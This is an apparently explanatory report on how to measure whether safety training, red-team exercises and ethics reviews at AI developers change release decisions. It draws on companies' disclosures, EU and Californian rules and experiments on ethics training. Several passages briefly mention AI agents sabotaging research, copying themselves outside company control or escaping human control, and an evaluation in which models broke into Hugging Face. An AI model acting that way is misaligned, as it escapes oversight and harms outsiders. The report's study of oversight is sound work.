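# Measuring whether safety training of AI lab engineers changes deployment decisions

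## How training could reach a release decision, and what counts as an effect

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) systems try to keep their staff from building or releasing something harmful. They teach employees about the risks of AI, have people test systems by attacking them before public release, and ask colleagues outside the development team to review planned products. These measures take money and working time, but they may not change any decisions. A company can train all its engineers and still release the same systems, on the same dates, with the same safeguards.

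To tell whether a safety course changed a release decision, an evaluator has to know who makes such decisions and how something an engineer learned in the course could influence them. The evaluator also needs some idea of what the company would have decided without the course.

### Training, red-team exercises and ethics reviews

Safety training here means what a developer teaches its staff about the risks of AI systems and the company's rules for handling them. (AI researchers also use the phrase for teaching a model to refuse harmful requests, which is a different subject.) Some of this training is very general. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) describes the Trust Code, an annual companywide course on business conduct that covers the importance of reporting concerns. OpenAI's own *Frontier Governance Framework* lists regular staff training among the company's protections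 against insider threats. Either kind of course might not make an engineer any better at judging whether a model is fit for release.

A red-team exercise is a planned attempt to make a system fail or cause harm, so that the developer finds its faults before release. OpenAI gives an example in its entry for the *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a disclosure scheme of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Before launching GPT-4o, it worked with more than 100 outside red teamers, who had access to successive versions of the model for several months. They came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them.

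In an ethics review, people outside the team that builds a product or plans a study assess it for possible harm. AI companies often call it something else, such as a launch review or risk review, and many of these reviews cover only the most severe dangers.

Training changes what people know, a red-team exercise mainly produces evidence that somebody then has to use, and a review makes that evidence part of the release procedure. An exercise can succeed without changing a release decision. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sets a goal for its red team to become better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the outside participants in its bug bounty programmes. Reaching that goal would show that the red team is good at finding faults, but Anthropic might still release what it would have released without the red team's work.

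### Who decides on a release

Frontier safety policies state how developers of the most capable models will test a model for severe risks and what safeguards they will apply. Twelve companies had published such a policy by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Nine of the twelve set conditions under which the company would halt a deployment. The policies differ a good deal on who makes that decision.

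Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the level and type of safeguards a model needs. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group's advice can range from approving a deployment to asking for further evaluation or stronger protections, but the company's leadership makes the final decision and can reject the advice. A board committee oversees these decisions and may reverse them, according to a 2025 table of company rules by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI.

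This arrangement may not last. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after its model Astra came close to a critical threshold for cyber capabilities. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI maintains that the team still exists. The team's status matters to an engineer with a concern because, by the Future of Life Institute's account, the team compiled the report on safeguards when OpenAI prepared GPT-5 for release in 2025.

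Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of its models and gives its reasons for going ahead. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the report and decide on any deployment plans that follow from it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can appoint directors. The board and the trust must also approve if a "marginal risk" argument plays a major role, meaning that Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by the danger that other developers' systems pose in any case. Under the earlier 2025 rules, as the Future of Life Institute described them, decisions went to the board and the trust before the company moved forward.

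It is harder to tell who decides on releases at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that has reached one of the framework's capability thresholds is normally released only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk, but the governance chapter does not name that function. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) describes a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that approves model releases, and a council of senior Google managers and members of the parent company's board that works alongside it. A commentary on the framework, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the governance chapter as thin. The criticism is fair, because an engineer who had only the framework could not tell whom to convince.

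Microsoft gives the final decision to the Executive Officers responsible for its AI governance programme, or to their delegates. They receive the model's risk ratings before and after safeguards, together with a recommendation. The recommendation must argue that the risk is now low or medium and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The officers must also judge whether staff prepared it in good faith. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* also mentions a central oversight process that verifies, before release, that teams have addressed the risks.

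All of these procedures require judgment. Google acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis", and Microsoft's officers have to weigh benefits against risks without a common scale for comparing them. An engineer's warning can therefore affect the decision, but an executive can just as easily set it aside.

### Why internal releases and test set-ups count

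A deployment decision is a decision to release a system, delay it, change it first, restrict it or cancel it. The definition must cover release to the company's own staff as well as to the public. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* explains why. Employees may secretly misuse a powerful model. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, may sabotage research or copy themselves to computers outside the company's control. Thieves can steal a model as soon as it exists. Testing a model only after staff have begun to use it is too late to prevent misuse or sabotage from within.

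Companies' safety practices for internal deployment varied in 2025. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute, one company had completed its external safety tests before broad internal deployment, another had completed them only afterwards, and a third had completed some of them beforehand. One company had no formal risk requirements for internal use. OpenAI replied that it would require additional safeguards during development for models at the "Critical" level of its Preparedness Framework, but that it had no such model at the time. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI designated Astra as its first model at that level because it can find and exploit unknown security flaws.

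The newer policies partly close the gap. Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover any unreleased model that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Google requires prior acceptance of the risk for "high-risk" internal deployments if the concern is that a model might escape human control or speed up AI research. For misuse by staff, it relies on background checks and access restrictions instead. OpenAI's governance framework covers internal use only in some cases, but its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with separate safeguards.

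How a test is set up can also be a deployment decision. The team normally decides which test to run, but a tester who gives a capable model a way onto the internet puts it in a position to harm outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. A launch review could not have prevented this, because the break-in did not depend on a launch. OpenAI responded by tightening its research environments, as its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed an even earlier check, which would require a developer to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. A study that looked only at launches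 would miss all of these decisions.

### Two routes from a course to a product

Training can change a product through engineering choices, without any executive knowing. An engineering choice is a decision a team can make itself, such as where to set a filter's threshold, whether to add a test or which permissions to give an agent. For example, an engineer who has learned how agents misuse broad file access can grant narrower access. The system is then safer when it reaches the review, and the release goes ahead on schedule.

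Other faults are ones the team can't fix itself, perhaps because the repair would take two months or because the whole product is a bad idea. In that case the engineer can only raise a concern and try to change a decision that others make. Four things have to happen for the concern to change that decision.

Somebody has to notice the fault. Safety training aims at this, and red-team exercises add more people who are looking.

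Whoever notices a problem has to raise it. To do that, they need to know where to go and have some confidence that speaking up will not end their career. Anthropic and Microsoft both accept anonymous reports and promise protection from retaliation. But the channels do not suit every concern. Anthropic's is for possible breaches of its policy, and an engineer may well think a filter is too weak even though the policy permits it.

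The concern then has to reach the person who decides. Anthropic sends internal feedback on a Risk Report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer along with the report, so a written objection has a good chance of reaching them. Where a safety team condenses many concerns into one recommendation, it can mention an objection only briefly or leave it out. An ethics review is supposed to help here by requiring someone to ask about concerns.

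Finally, the decision-maker has to act on the concern. A course for engineers doesn't affect this step unless the executives also take a course.

### The chain in numbers

Suppose that engineers notice 60% of serious faults and raise half of those they notice. Of the concerns they raise, 70% reach the decision-maker, who acts on 30% of what arrives. These figures are invented for illustration. The share of faults that change a release is then

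0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.063,

or about 6.3%. Each figure is the chance of a step given that the previous step has happened, which is why one may multiply them. The table shows what various improvements would achieve.

| Change | Notice | Raise | Reach | Act | Faults that change a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 6.3% |
| Training improves noticing | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 8.4% |
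| Staff speak up more | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 8.8% |
| Concerns travel better | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 8.1% |
| Decision-makers act more often | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 10.5% |
| Decision-makers act twice as often | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 12.6% |
| Engineers notice and raise everything | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 21.0% |

An improvement of 20 percentage points helps most at the weakest step, which in this example is the decision-maker's willingness to act. Even if engineers performed perfectly, 79% of faults would not influence a release. If executives heeded almost every warning and engineers noticed little, training engineers would help more than making executives more willing to act. Choosing sensibly between the two requires an estimate of each step. A good course may also produce a small effect for reasons unrelated to the course. With 100 serious faults a year, better noticing would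 change about two more releases (counting one fault per release), which would be difficult to distinguish from chance.

The steps may also influence one another. Training might lead engineers to notice more minor faults, which executives have less reason to act on. If the chance of noticing a fault rose from 0.6 to 0.8 while the chance of action fell from 0.3 to 0.225, the result would still be 6.3%.

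Counting only changed releases can also make a useful course look harmful, because engineers may repair faults themselves. Suppose engineers notice 60 of 100 faults. Before the course, all 60 go through the remaining steps and change about 6.3 releases. After the course, engineers quietly repair 20 of them, and the other 40 go through the same steps and change about 4.2 releases. Fewer releases change, but the company now deals with about 24 faults instead of about six. An evaluation therefore has to record both engineering choices and deployment decisions.

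### Four levels of training evaluation

The usual scheme for judging a course comes from the American training specialist Donald Kirkpatrick, who first published it in 1959. It has four levels:

1. Reaction: what participants thought of the course, usually from a questionnaire on the last day.
2. Learning: what they know or can do afterwards, usually from a test.
3. Behaviour: what they do differently at work. Specialists call the use on the job of what people learned in a course the transfer of training.
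4. Results: what changes for the organisation.

For an AI developer, behaviour means engineering choices and the concerns that staff raise. Results means deployment decisions and, in the end, avoided harm. A completion rate, the share of staff who finished a course, records only attendance, which is below the level of reaction.

People using the scheme may be tempted to measure only the levels that are easy to measure and assume the rest. The psychologists George Alliger and Elizabeth Janak objected in 1989 that users tend to assume each level causes the next, though there was little evidence for this. Even when engineers rate a course highly, they may learn nothing from it. They may pass a test on the reporting rules but keep quiet in the week before a launch, when a concern would hold up 50 colleagues. Or they may speak up, clearly and in time, and be overruled.

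Measures of behaviour can mislead, because a course that encourages people to speak up will produce more reports even if the number of faults stays the same. This reporting effect can make a successful course look like a decline in safety. Results also need careful interpretation, because a changed decision is not necessarily a better one. For example, a release delayed over a false alarm is also an effect of training, but it harms the company.

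### What would have happened otherwise

Training changed a decision if the decision differs from its counterfactual, which is what the company would have decided without the training. The same definition applies to an exercise or a review. For a single release, let Y₁ be 1 if the company changes the release when its engineers have had the training, and 0 if it does not. Let Y₀ be the same for engineers without the training. The effect is Y₁ − Y₀. Only one of the two outcomes happens, so nobody can observe the effect on a single release. Researchers can estimate an average effect by comparing a group with training to a group without it, but the estimate is only reliable to the extent that the groups are otherwise similar.

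When training is voluntary, the engineers who sign up can differ from those who don't. Suppose a company has 100 engineers who all notice the same number of faults. Forty are cautious by temperament and raise 60% of the faults they notice, while the other 60 raise 20%. The company offers a voluntary course that has no effect, and 30 of the cautious engineers and 10 of the others sign up. The trained group now raises 50% of the faults it notices, and the untrained group about 27%. The company could accurately report that trained engineers are nearly twice as likely to raise a fault they notice, but the whole difference comes from who signed up. If the company had chosen the 40 by lot, both groups would have raised about 36%, apart from chance variation. This is why randomised experiments assign people or teams to training by chance.

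Selection can also make a course look worse than it is. If managers send the teams with the riskiest products first, the trained teams will have more faults and more delayed releases than the others, with or without the training.

Comparing a company with its own past doesn't isolate the effect of training, because other things change in the meantime. In August 2026, within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI was securing its research environments, expanding its monitoring of models' written reasoning and rewriting its Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI had also introduced a safety course that month, the course would have looked very effective regardless of what it taught.

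The same difficulty is harder to notice with red-team exercises and ethics reviews, because a delay that follows a finding looks like its result. When a company delays a release after its red team finds a fault, the exercise changed the decision only if the company would otherwise have released the system with the fault in it. A routine test might have found the same fault a week later, or the product might already have been running late.

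## What AI companies disclose and what regulators ask them to show

Outsiders cannot see what an AI company would have released without its safety training. They depend on what companies publish, which is mostly how many people took a course or how many products went through a review. Regulators have begun to ask for more, but much of what they ask for stays confidential.

### Microsoft's figures

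Microsoft appears to publish the most detailed figures on staff training of any large AI developer. Its 2026 *Responsible AI Transparency Report* states that 99% of employees have completed the latest edition of Trust Code, the companywide conduct course, in which responsible AI is one of the most prominent topics. More than 3,000 engineers attended internal workshops on threat modelling for AI agents, which means working out in advance how an agent could go wrong or be attacked. A programme for machine learning and data science staff has held over 45 sessions on responsible AI since January 2026, with more than 4,000 attendees across the sessions. Microsoft also offered over 500 AI-related educational resources in 2025, from live classes to reference documents, and introduced learning paths for different roles in 2026.

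The workshops are the most relevant of these to engineering choices because they covered faults that engineers can address, such as an agent misusing a tool or gaining permissions it should not have. Microsoft states that the training helped product teams find and reduce such risks, but it gives no test results and does not compare the threat models of teams that attended with those of teams that did not.

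According to the same report, nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features went through pre-release review from July 2025 to June 2026. Another programme, Sensitive Uses, covers systems that could affect a person's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. It handled more than 450 cases, of which more than 30% involved AI agents or similar automation and nearly 30% were custom products. Microsoft's AI Red Team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025.

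Microsoft does not say in the report how many releases it changed, delayed or refused because of a review. It has rules that should sometimes stop a release. For example, staff may not deploy outside companies' AI applications for uses on a restricted list, and the team behind a customer-service agent halts deployment if the agent falls short in quality tests. Microsoft does not disclose how often either rule has stopped a deployment. Its case studies describe safeguards that teams added before launch, but a few cases that the company chose cannot show how common such changes are.

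It isn't clear what the figure of 2,500 counts, because Microsoft variously describes it as cases submitted for guidance, reviews conducted and releases assessed. An outsider would also want to know whether the reviews stopped any releases from reaching the public, and if so, why.

Microsoft could probably publish a breakdown of its review outcomes. It already does this for security reports. Its response centre received over 11,000 submissions in 2025, more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases, and the company classed 28% of reported cases as "not a vulnerability". The categories for reviews might be released as proposed, released after changes, delayed, withdrawn by the team and refused. However, details of a refused custom product could identify the customer, and critics might blame a high refusal rate on reckless teams or a low one on lax reviewers. Publishing only annual totals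 would at least avoid identifying customers.

### What changed since the 2025 report

Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) allows a rough comparison.

| Measure | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who completed the conduct course | 99% | 99% |
| Responsible AI learning sessions | 7 in 2024 | Over 45 since January 2026 |
| Attendees at those sessions | 6,798 | More than 4,000 |
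| Generative AI cases for review | More than 1,300 in 2024 | Nearly 2,500, July 2025 to June 2026 |
| Red-team operations | 67 in 2024 | More than 100 in 2025 |

The completion rate was 99% both times, so it cannot explain any difference between the two years. Microsoft had about 228,000 employees in mid-2025, so only about 2,300 would not have finished the course. Many of them may have been new or on leave, which would make them a poor comparison group.

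The near doubling in reviews does not show that Microsoft became more cautious, because it may have built more generative AI products. The two periods are not consecutive, since the first half of 2025 falls between them. Microsoft also changed how reviews work. Employees now answer a few factual questions about a product, and a tool selects the requirements that apply. This may well be a sensible way to spend less time on harmless features, but it is unclear whether total scrutiny rose without knowing how many of the 2,500 cases received close attention.

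The learning sessions are even harder to compare. Average attendance fell from about 970 to about 90, but the figures come from two different programmes, and a class of 90 may teach engineers more than a lecture to 970. The same person may also be counted several times in either total. Microsoft did report 1,020 unique attendees for one event in late 2024.

The 2025 report's chapters on building and releasing AI systems contain no count of refused releases either.

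### Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI

In its 2022 *An update on our work in responsible innovation*, Google reported that more than 32,000 employees had taken part in training on its AI Principles. More than 13,000 had taken the Responsible Innovation Challenge, a series of online puzzles and quizzes that Google designed partly to measure how well staff remembered ethical concepts. These quizzes come closer to evidence of learning than anything in Microsoft's reports, but Google did not report the scores in the update.

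Comparable training figures for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI do not appear to be public. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 states that employees have whistleblower protections if they report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies. This statement does not show whether any employee has made such a report.

When Anthropic updated its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024, it listed times it had not fully followed the previous version, including a set of evaluations it finished three days late. The lapse was small, but the disclosure describes what people did at work. Several years of such disclosures could show whether the company was getting better at following its own rules, although they would not show that training was the reason.

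The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which grades AI companies on their safety practices, assesses whether a company publishes its whistleblowing policy, the quality of that policy, and the company's reporting culture and track record. In the July 2025 edition, OpenAI was the only one of seven companies that had published its full policy. A public policy lets outsiders check that engineers have somewhere to report concerns, but they need other evidence to find out whether engineers use it.

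The table sorts the published figures by Kirkpatrick's four levels: reaction, learning, behaviour and results. The figures in Microsoft's 2025 report belong at the same levels as their 2026 equivalents.

| Published figure | Company | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 99% completed the conduct course | Microsoft | Below reaction: attendance |
| Over 3,000 engineers at threat-modelling workshops | Microsoft | Below reaction: attendance |
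| Over 4,000 attendees at learning sessions | Microsoft | Below reaction: attendance |
| Over 500 educational resources | Microsoft | Below reaction: courses on offer |
| Over 32,000 employees in AI Principles training | Google | Below reaction: attendance |
| Over 13,000 participants in an ethics quiz | Google | Below reaction: scores would show learning |
| Nearly 2,500 generative AI reviews and over 450 Sensitive Uses reviews | Microsoft | None: review activity |
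| Over 100 red-team operations | Microsoft | None: red-team activity |
| Over 100 outside red teamers for GPT-4o | OpenAI | None: red-team activity |
| One set of evaluations three days late | Anthropic | Behaviour, with no link to training |

No company in the table has published a figure for reaction, learning or results. They may have such figures internally, since most course providers at least hand out a questionnaire. Companies do measure results when they want to promote a product. Microsoft, for example, reports that its human resources teams handled 20% more cases after they began using its Copilot assistant, which the number of staff with a Copilot account would not have shown.

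### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. These companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, or by other means, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The overview gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission can enforce the rules. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

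In Measure 8.3, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, ask signatories to promote "a healthy risk culture". They give seven examples of indicators:

1. Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the company's safety framework clearly to staff.
2. People can discuss decisions about systemic risk openly and challenge them.
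3. Staff who assess risks have enough independence, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking.
4. Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels for doing so and understand the framework.
5. Staff actively use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on reports appropriately.
6. The company tells workers about its whistleblower protection policy every year and keeps the policy easy to find.
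7. The company does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true.

The fourth and fifth indicators cover much more than attendance. A survey on whether staff understand the framework is about learning, and one on whether they feel able to speak up is relevant to whether they will report a fault they have noticed. Use of the reporting channels is behaviour. The second half of the fifth indicator, on whether the company acts on reports, covers the last step before a changed decision. None of the seven indicators covers the first step, which is whether engineers notice faults.

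These indicators are only examples, so a signatory can promote a healthy risk culture without conducting a survey. Samwald and colleagues set no minimum response rate and do not define "actively used". A reporting channel may go unused because a company has few problems or because staff are afraid to report them. A rise in reports after a course could also be only the reporting effect. The survey would be more useful if companies compared staff who had taken a course with similar staff still waiting for it, but the Code does not recommend or require this comparison.

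The record-keeping duty may be more useful to an evaluator. Under Measure 10.1, signatories must keep track of the "key decisions" they make in assessing and reducing systemic risk, and show them to the EU's AI Office on request. They can keep this information in separate places and compile it only when the office asks. The measure also requires them to keep technical documentation, including descriptions of evaluations and safeguards, for at least ten years after a model goes on the market, but it sets no separate period for the record of decisions.

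This falls short of a decision log, which would be a dated record of each release proposal, the concerns raised, the evidence seen, the decision and the reasons for it. A company could record that it approved a model and leave out that two engineers objected. It must justify choosing a particular safety practice if it relies on that practice to comply with the chapter, but Measure 10.1 does not generally require it to give reasons for every decision.

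Measure 1.3 also requires signatories to assess their safety framework at least every 12 months once a model is on the market, and sooner if they have grounds to think that the framework, or their compliance with it, is failing. The assessment must list any instances where the company did not follow the framework and explain why. Anthropic's late evaluations would belong in such a list. Over several years, these assessments could show whether lapses became rarer after a company changed its training, as long as the company looked for them equally hard each year.

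The public will see little of this, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. The European Commission says the chapter is relevant only to the small number of providers with the most advanced models. The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting put that number at about 5 to 15 in a statement reproduced in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text. They also warned of gaps in the legal protection of whistleblowers and asked the AI Office to set up its own reporting channel, which the Commission did in November 2025.

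### The AI literacy duty

Article 4 of the AI Act applies far more widely, to companies that provide AI systems and organisations that use them. It originally required them to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills and knowledge to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities and risks.

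The duty nearly disappeared after the Commission proposed in November 2025 to replace it with measures that would only encourage AI literacy, as Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms* describes. Members of the European Parliament wanted to keep a requirement for companies and voted 569 to 45 for a package of amendments that included it, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The revised regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation.

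Providers and users of AI systems must still take measures to support AI literacy among their staff. They no longer have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level, according to *EU AI Act* (2026), an explanation by the German learning platform AI Campus. The requirement has shifted from learning, in Kirkpatrick's terms, to mainly effort. A company that runs a reasonable course has a good argument that it complies, even if some participants learn little.

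Muñoz-Gallego (2026), in *Artículo 4 del Reglamento Europeo de Inteligencia Artificial*, reports that the EU has clarified that no course or certificate is enough by itself to guarantee compliance. Article 4 is still of limited use as a test of safety training at an AI developer, because an engineer can be fully literate about AI and still not report a weak filter.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenues above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines roughly as risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must describe the internal governance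 practices that ensure the company carries it out. It must also explain how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively internally.

The law doesn't require staff training or any measurement of its effect. It does forbid large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company that includes a training commitment in its framework, ignores it, and misleads the public about this could therefore be penalized.

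SB 53 is more specific about what happens after somebody raises a concern. Large developers must have an internal channel for anonymous reports and give the person who reported a concern monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and their responses with the company's officers and directors, except those accused of wrongdoing in a report. These duties produce records of whether a concern reaches senior people and whether they act on it, both of which are otherwise hard to observe.

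The channel is for employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It may not cover an ordinary product engineer, or a concern about a fault that would harm ten people. From 2027, the state's Attorney General must publish anonymised information each year about the employee reports the office receives. Internal reports, which are likely to be more numerous, stay inside the company.

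### The US Justice Department's questions

The most direct official question about the effect of training comes from criminal law. The US Justice Department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, apparently last revised in September 2024, guides prosecutors in deciding how to treat a company under investigation. It tells them to consider whether the company's compliance programme is well designed, has enough resources and authority, and works in practice.

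Prosecutors should ask how the company has measured the effectiveness of its training, whether it has tested employees on what they learned, and what it does about those who fail. They should also ask whether the company has evaluated the effect of training on "employee behavior or operations". A company could not answer any of these questions with a completion rate. The questions cover learning, behaviour and, depending on how one reads "operations", results.

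Other questions in the guidance would also suit AI developers. Prosecutors should ask whether a company checks that employees know about its hotline and feel comfortable using it, and whether it has stopped, modified or further scrutinised any transactions because of compliance concerns. Microsoft's report lacks the equivalent count of releases stopped, modified or further scrutinised because of such concerns.

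Prosecutors use the guidance when they suspect a crime, and releasing a badly tested model is usually not one, so the guidance does not bind AI companies in their ordinary work. Companies' answers generally stay between them and the government. The department also does not explain how to separate a course's effect from everything else that changed at the same time, so a company could offer a simple before-and-after comparison. Still, the department has asked companies in every industry these questions for years, so it is hard to argue that they are unreasonable for AI developers.

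### Are activity counts worthless?

A critic might argue that none of the attendance and review figures carry information about safety, because a company can produce them without changing a single product. If two developers each reviewed 2,500 products a year, and one changed five of them while the other changed 500, the figures that companies publish today would look the same for both. Activity counts may even do harm if managers try to raise them, since the easiest way to raise completion rates is to shorten the course.

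Defenders can reply that a course cannot affect people it never reaches. That is largely right, and it makes low figures more informative than high ones. Microsoft had about 80,000 people in product research and development in mid-2025, so 3,000 engineers would be about 4% of them. Suppose the workshops raised the share of serious faults that participants notice from 60% to 80%, and that faults are spread evenly across the staff. The average would rise only to

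0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.6 = 0.608,

or 60.8%. With the invented figures used earlier for the other steps, the share of faults that change a release would go from 6.3% to 6.4%. Even an excellent workshop would have almost no visible effect on the company as a whole.

If the 3,000 attendees included most of the engineers who build AI agents, the 4% figure understates how well the workshops reached the relevant staff. The workshops could also affect people who did not attend, because one participant may rewrite a template that 50 colleagues use. Microsoft does not publish the share of each product group that attended, which an outsider would need to judge the workshops' reach.

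High figures support much weaker conclusions. A 99% completion rate rules out the explanation that a course failed because nobody took it, but doesn't show whether the course taught anything or whether anyone used it at work. The counts therefore have some value, despite the critic's claim that they are worthless, but the critic is right that no number of completed courses or reviews can show that a release decision changed.

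## Randomised experiments on training and written rules

Experiments that randomly assign people to training can show whether a course changed anything, which attendance counts cannot. Most of these experiments took place outside AI companies. They measured quiz scores, answers to hypothetical cases, clicks on fake emails and small choices at work, all of which are some way from a deployment decision. Even on these measures, most of the effects were small, brief or absent.

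### Reading the rules

Companies often assume that staff will know a written policy once they have been sent it. *Is Less More?* (Koebis, Oded and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by randomly assigning 1,235 employees of an international technology company to four groups. One group received a traditional 19-page anti-bribery policy in legal language, another a two-page version, a third a single page with illustrations, and the fourth nothing. All four groups then took a test on the rules, answered questions about what behaviour they thought was normal, and played a bribery game for real money.

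None of the three versions of the policy raised test scores or reduced bribery in the game compared with no policy. The short versions did no better than the long one.

The company was about to introduce its first anti-corruption policy, according to Radical Compliance's *Study*, a blog post about the experiment. An easy test might explain the result. For one question, employees had to pick which of four situations was not a warning sign under the policy, and a sensible person could probably do that without having read it. The comparison group may also have learned some of the rules from a new code of conduct that the company had published some months earlier. A time limit does not explain the result, because employees could read for as long as they liked.

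Almost everyone knows that bribery is wrong, but an engineer at an AI developer can't work out from common sense which test result requires a further review, or who has to approve internal use of an agent. Staff there may therefore learn more from a written policy than participants did here. The company could easily check this by sending a new policy to a random half of its staff a week early and giving everyone the same quiz.

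McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, studied people whose work is closer to that of AI engineers. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture rested on the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing. This group saw a short version of the code and could open the full text. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards.

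Everyone then considered 11 cases, many of them adapted from dilemmas that developers had posted on an online forum. For each case, they chose one of two actions or answered that they were unsure. The code made no statistically significant difference in any case, for students or professionals. In one case, they chose between copying work data to a personal hard drive to continue at home and staying late at the office. Ten percent of professionals with the code and 11% of those without it chose the hard drive.

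The sample was too small to rule out a useful effect, as McNamara and colleagues partly acknowledge. The case most relevant to safety training concerned the responsibility to report a problem. Of the 49 professionals with the code, 35 (71%) chose the first of the two actions, compared with 33 of 56 (59%) without it. The difference is 12.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −6 to +31 points, so the code may have had no effect in this case or may have changed almost a third of the answers. Several earlier experiments in other fields found fewer unethical decisions among people who had a code, but others found no effect.

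Knowledge of a real scandal may have mattered more than the code. One case resembled the Volkswagen emissions affair, in which software made diesel cars run cleanly only when it detected an official test. Nineteen students mentioned the affair, and none of them was willing to write such software. Students who did not mention it were more willing. But knowledge of the affair was not randomly assigned, and students who follow the news may be more careful anyway. An AI developer could test the idea by adding an account of a real failure, such as the Hugging Face break-in, to a random half of its courses.

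### What colleagues seem to think

In the anti-bribery experiment, employees' beliefs about what was normal predicted their choices better than which text they had read. Those who thought bribery was normal were more likely to bribe in the game. According to Radical Compliance, employees who strongly disapproved of bribery also scored better on the test of the rules.

These findings are correlational because the researchers did not assign beliefs at random. A person who is willing to bribe may assume that everyone else is too. If so, the willingness produces the belief, and correcting the belief would not change the behaviour.

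Grabher-Meyer (2025), in *Anti-corruption and compliance policies*, varied people's beliefs about their peers' training. Law students in Ukraine were randomly assigned to take an integrity course or not. They later played a bribery game as intermediaries who could help a corrupt deal along. Before the game, some randomly chosen students learned that most of their peers had completed the course.

The course alone had little effect. But students who heard that their peers had taken it behaved more ethically, whether or not they had taken it themselves. They overestimated how honest the course had made their peers and tried to match that level of honesty.

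If the same happens in companies, announcing a high completion rate might influence staff even when the course does not. Knowing that 99% of their colleagues had completed the conduct course might make Microsoft's employees behave a little better. But an effect that rests on a mistaken belief may not last, because engineers work with their colleagues every day and would soon notice if nobody ever delayed a launch.

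*Improving compliance with COVID-19 guidance* (Arroyos-Calvera, Drouvelis and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to use social norms in a workplace, a research centre of the University of Birmingham and Rolls-Royce. The researchers introduced three measures in turn over 12 weeks in 2020 and compared those weeks with weeks with no measure. They did not run a randomised experiment because only about 75 people worked on site and they met constantly, so a trained group would have influenced an untrained one.

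Staff first received a daily email saying that most colleagues believed people should eat lunch at their desks or outdoors and follow the one-way system. Later they could sign a pledge to follow the COVID-19 rules, and then they drew safety posters for display at the centre. Fifty-seven people answered at least one daily questionnaire on how well they and their colleagues were complying.

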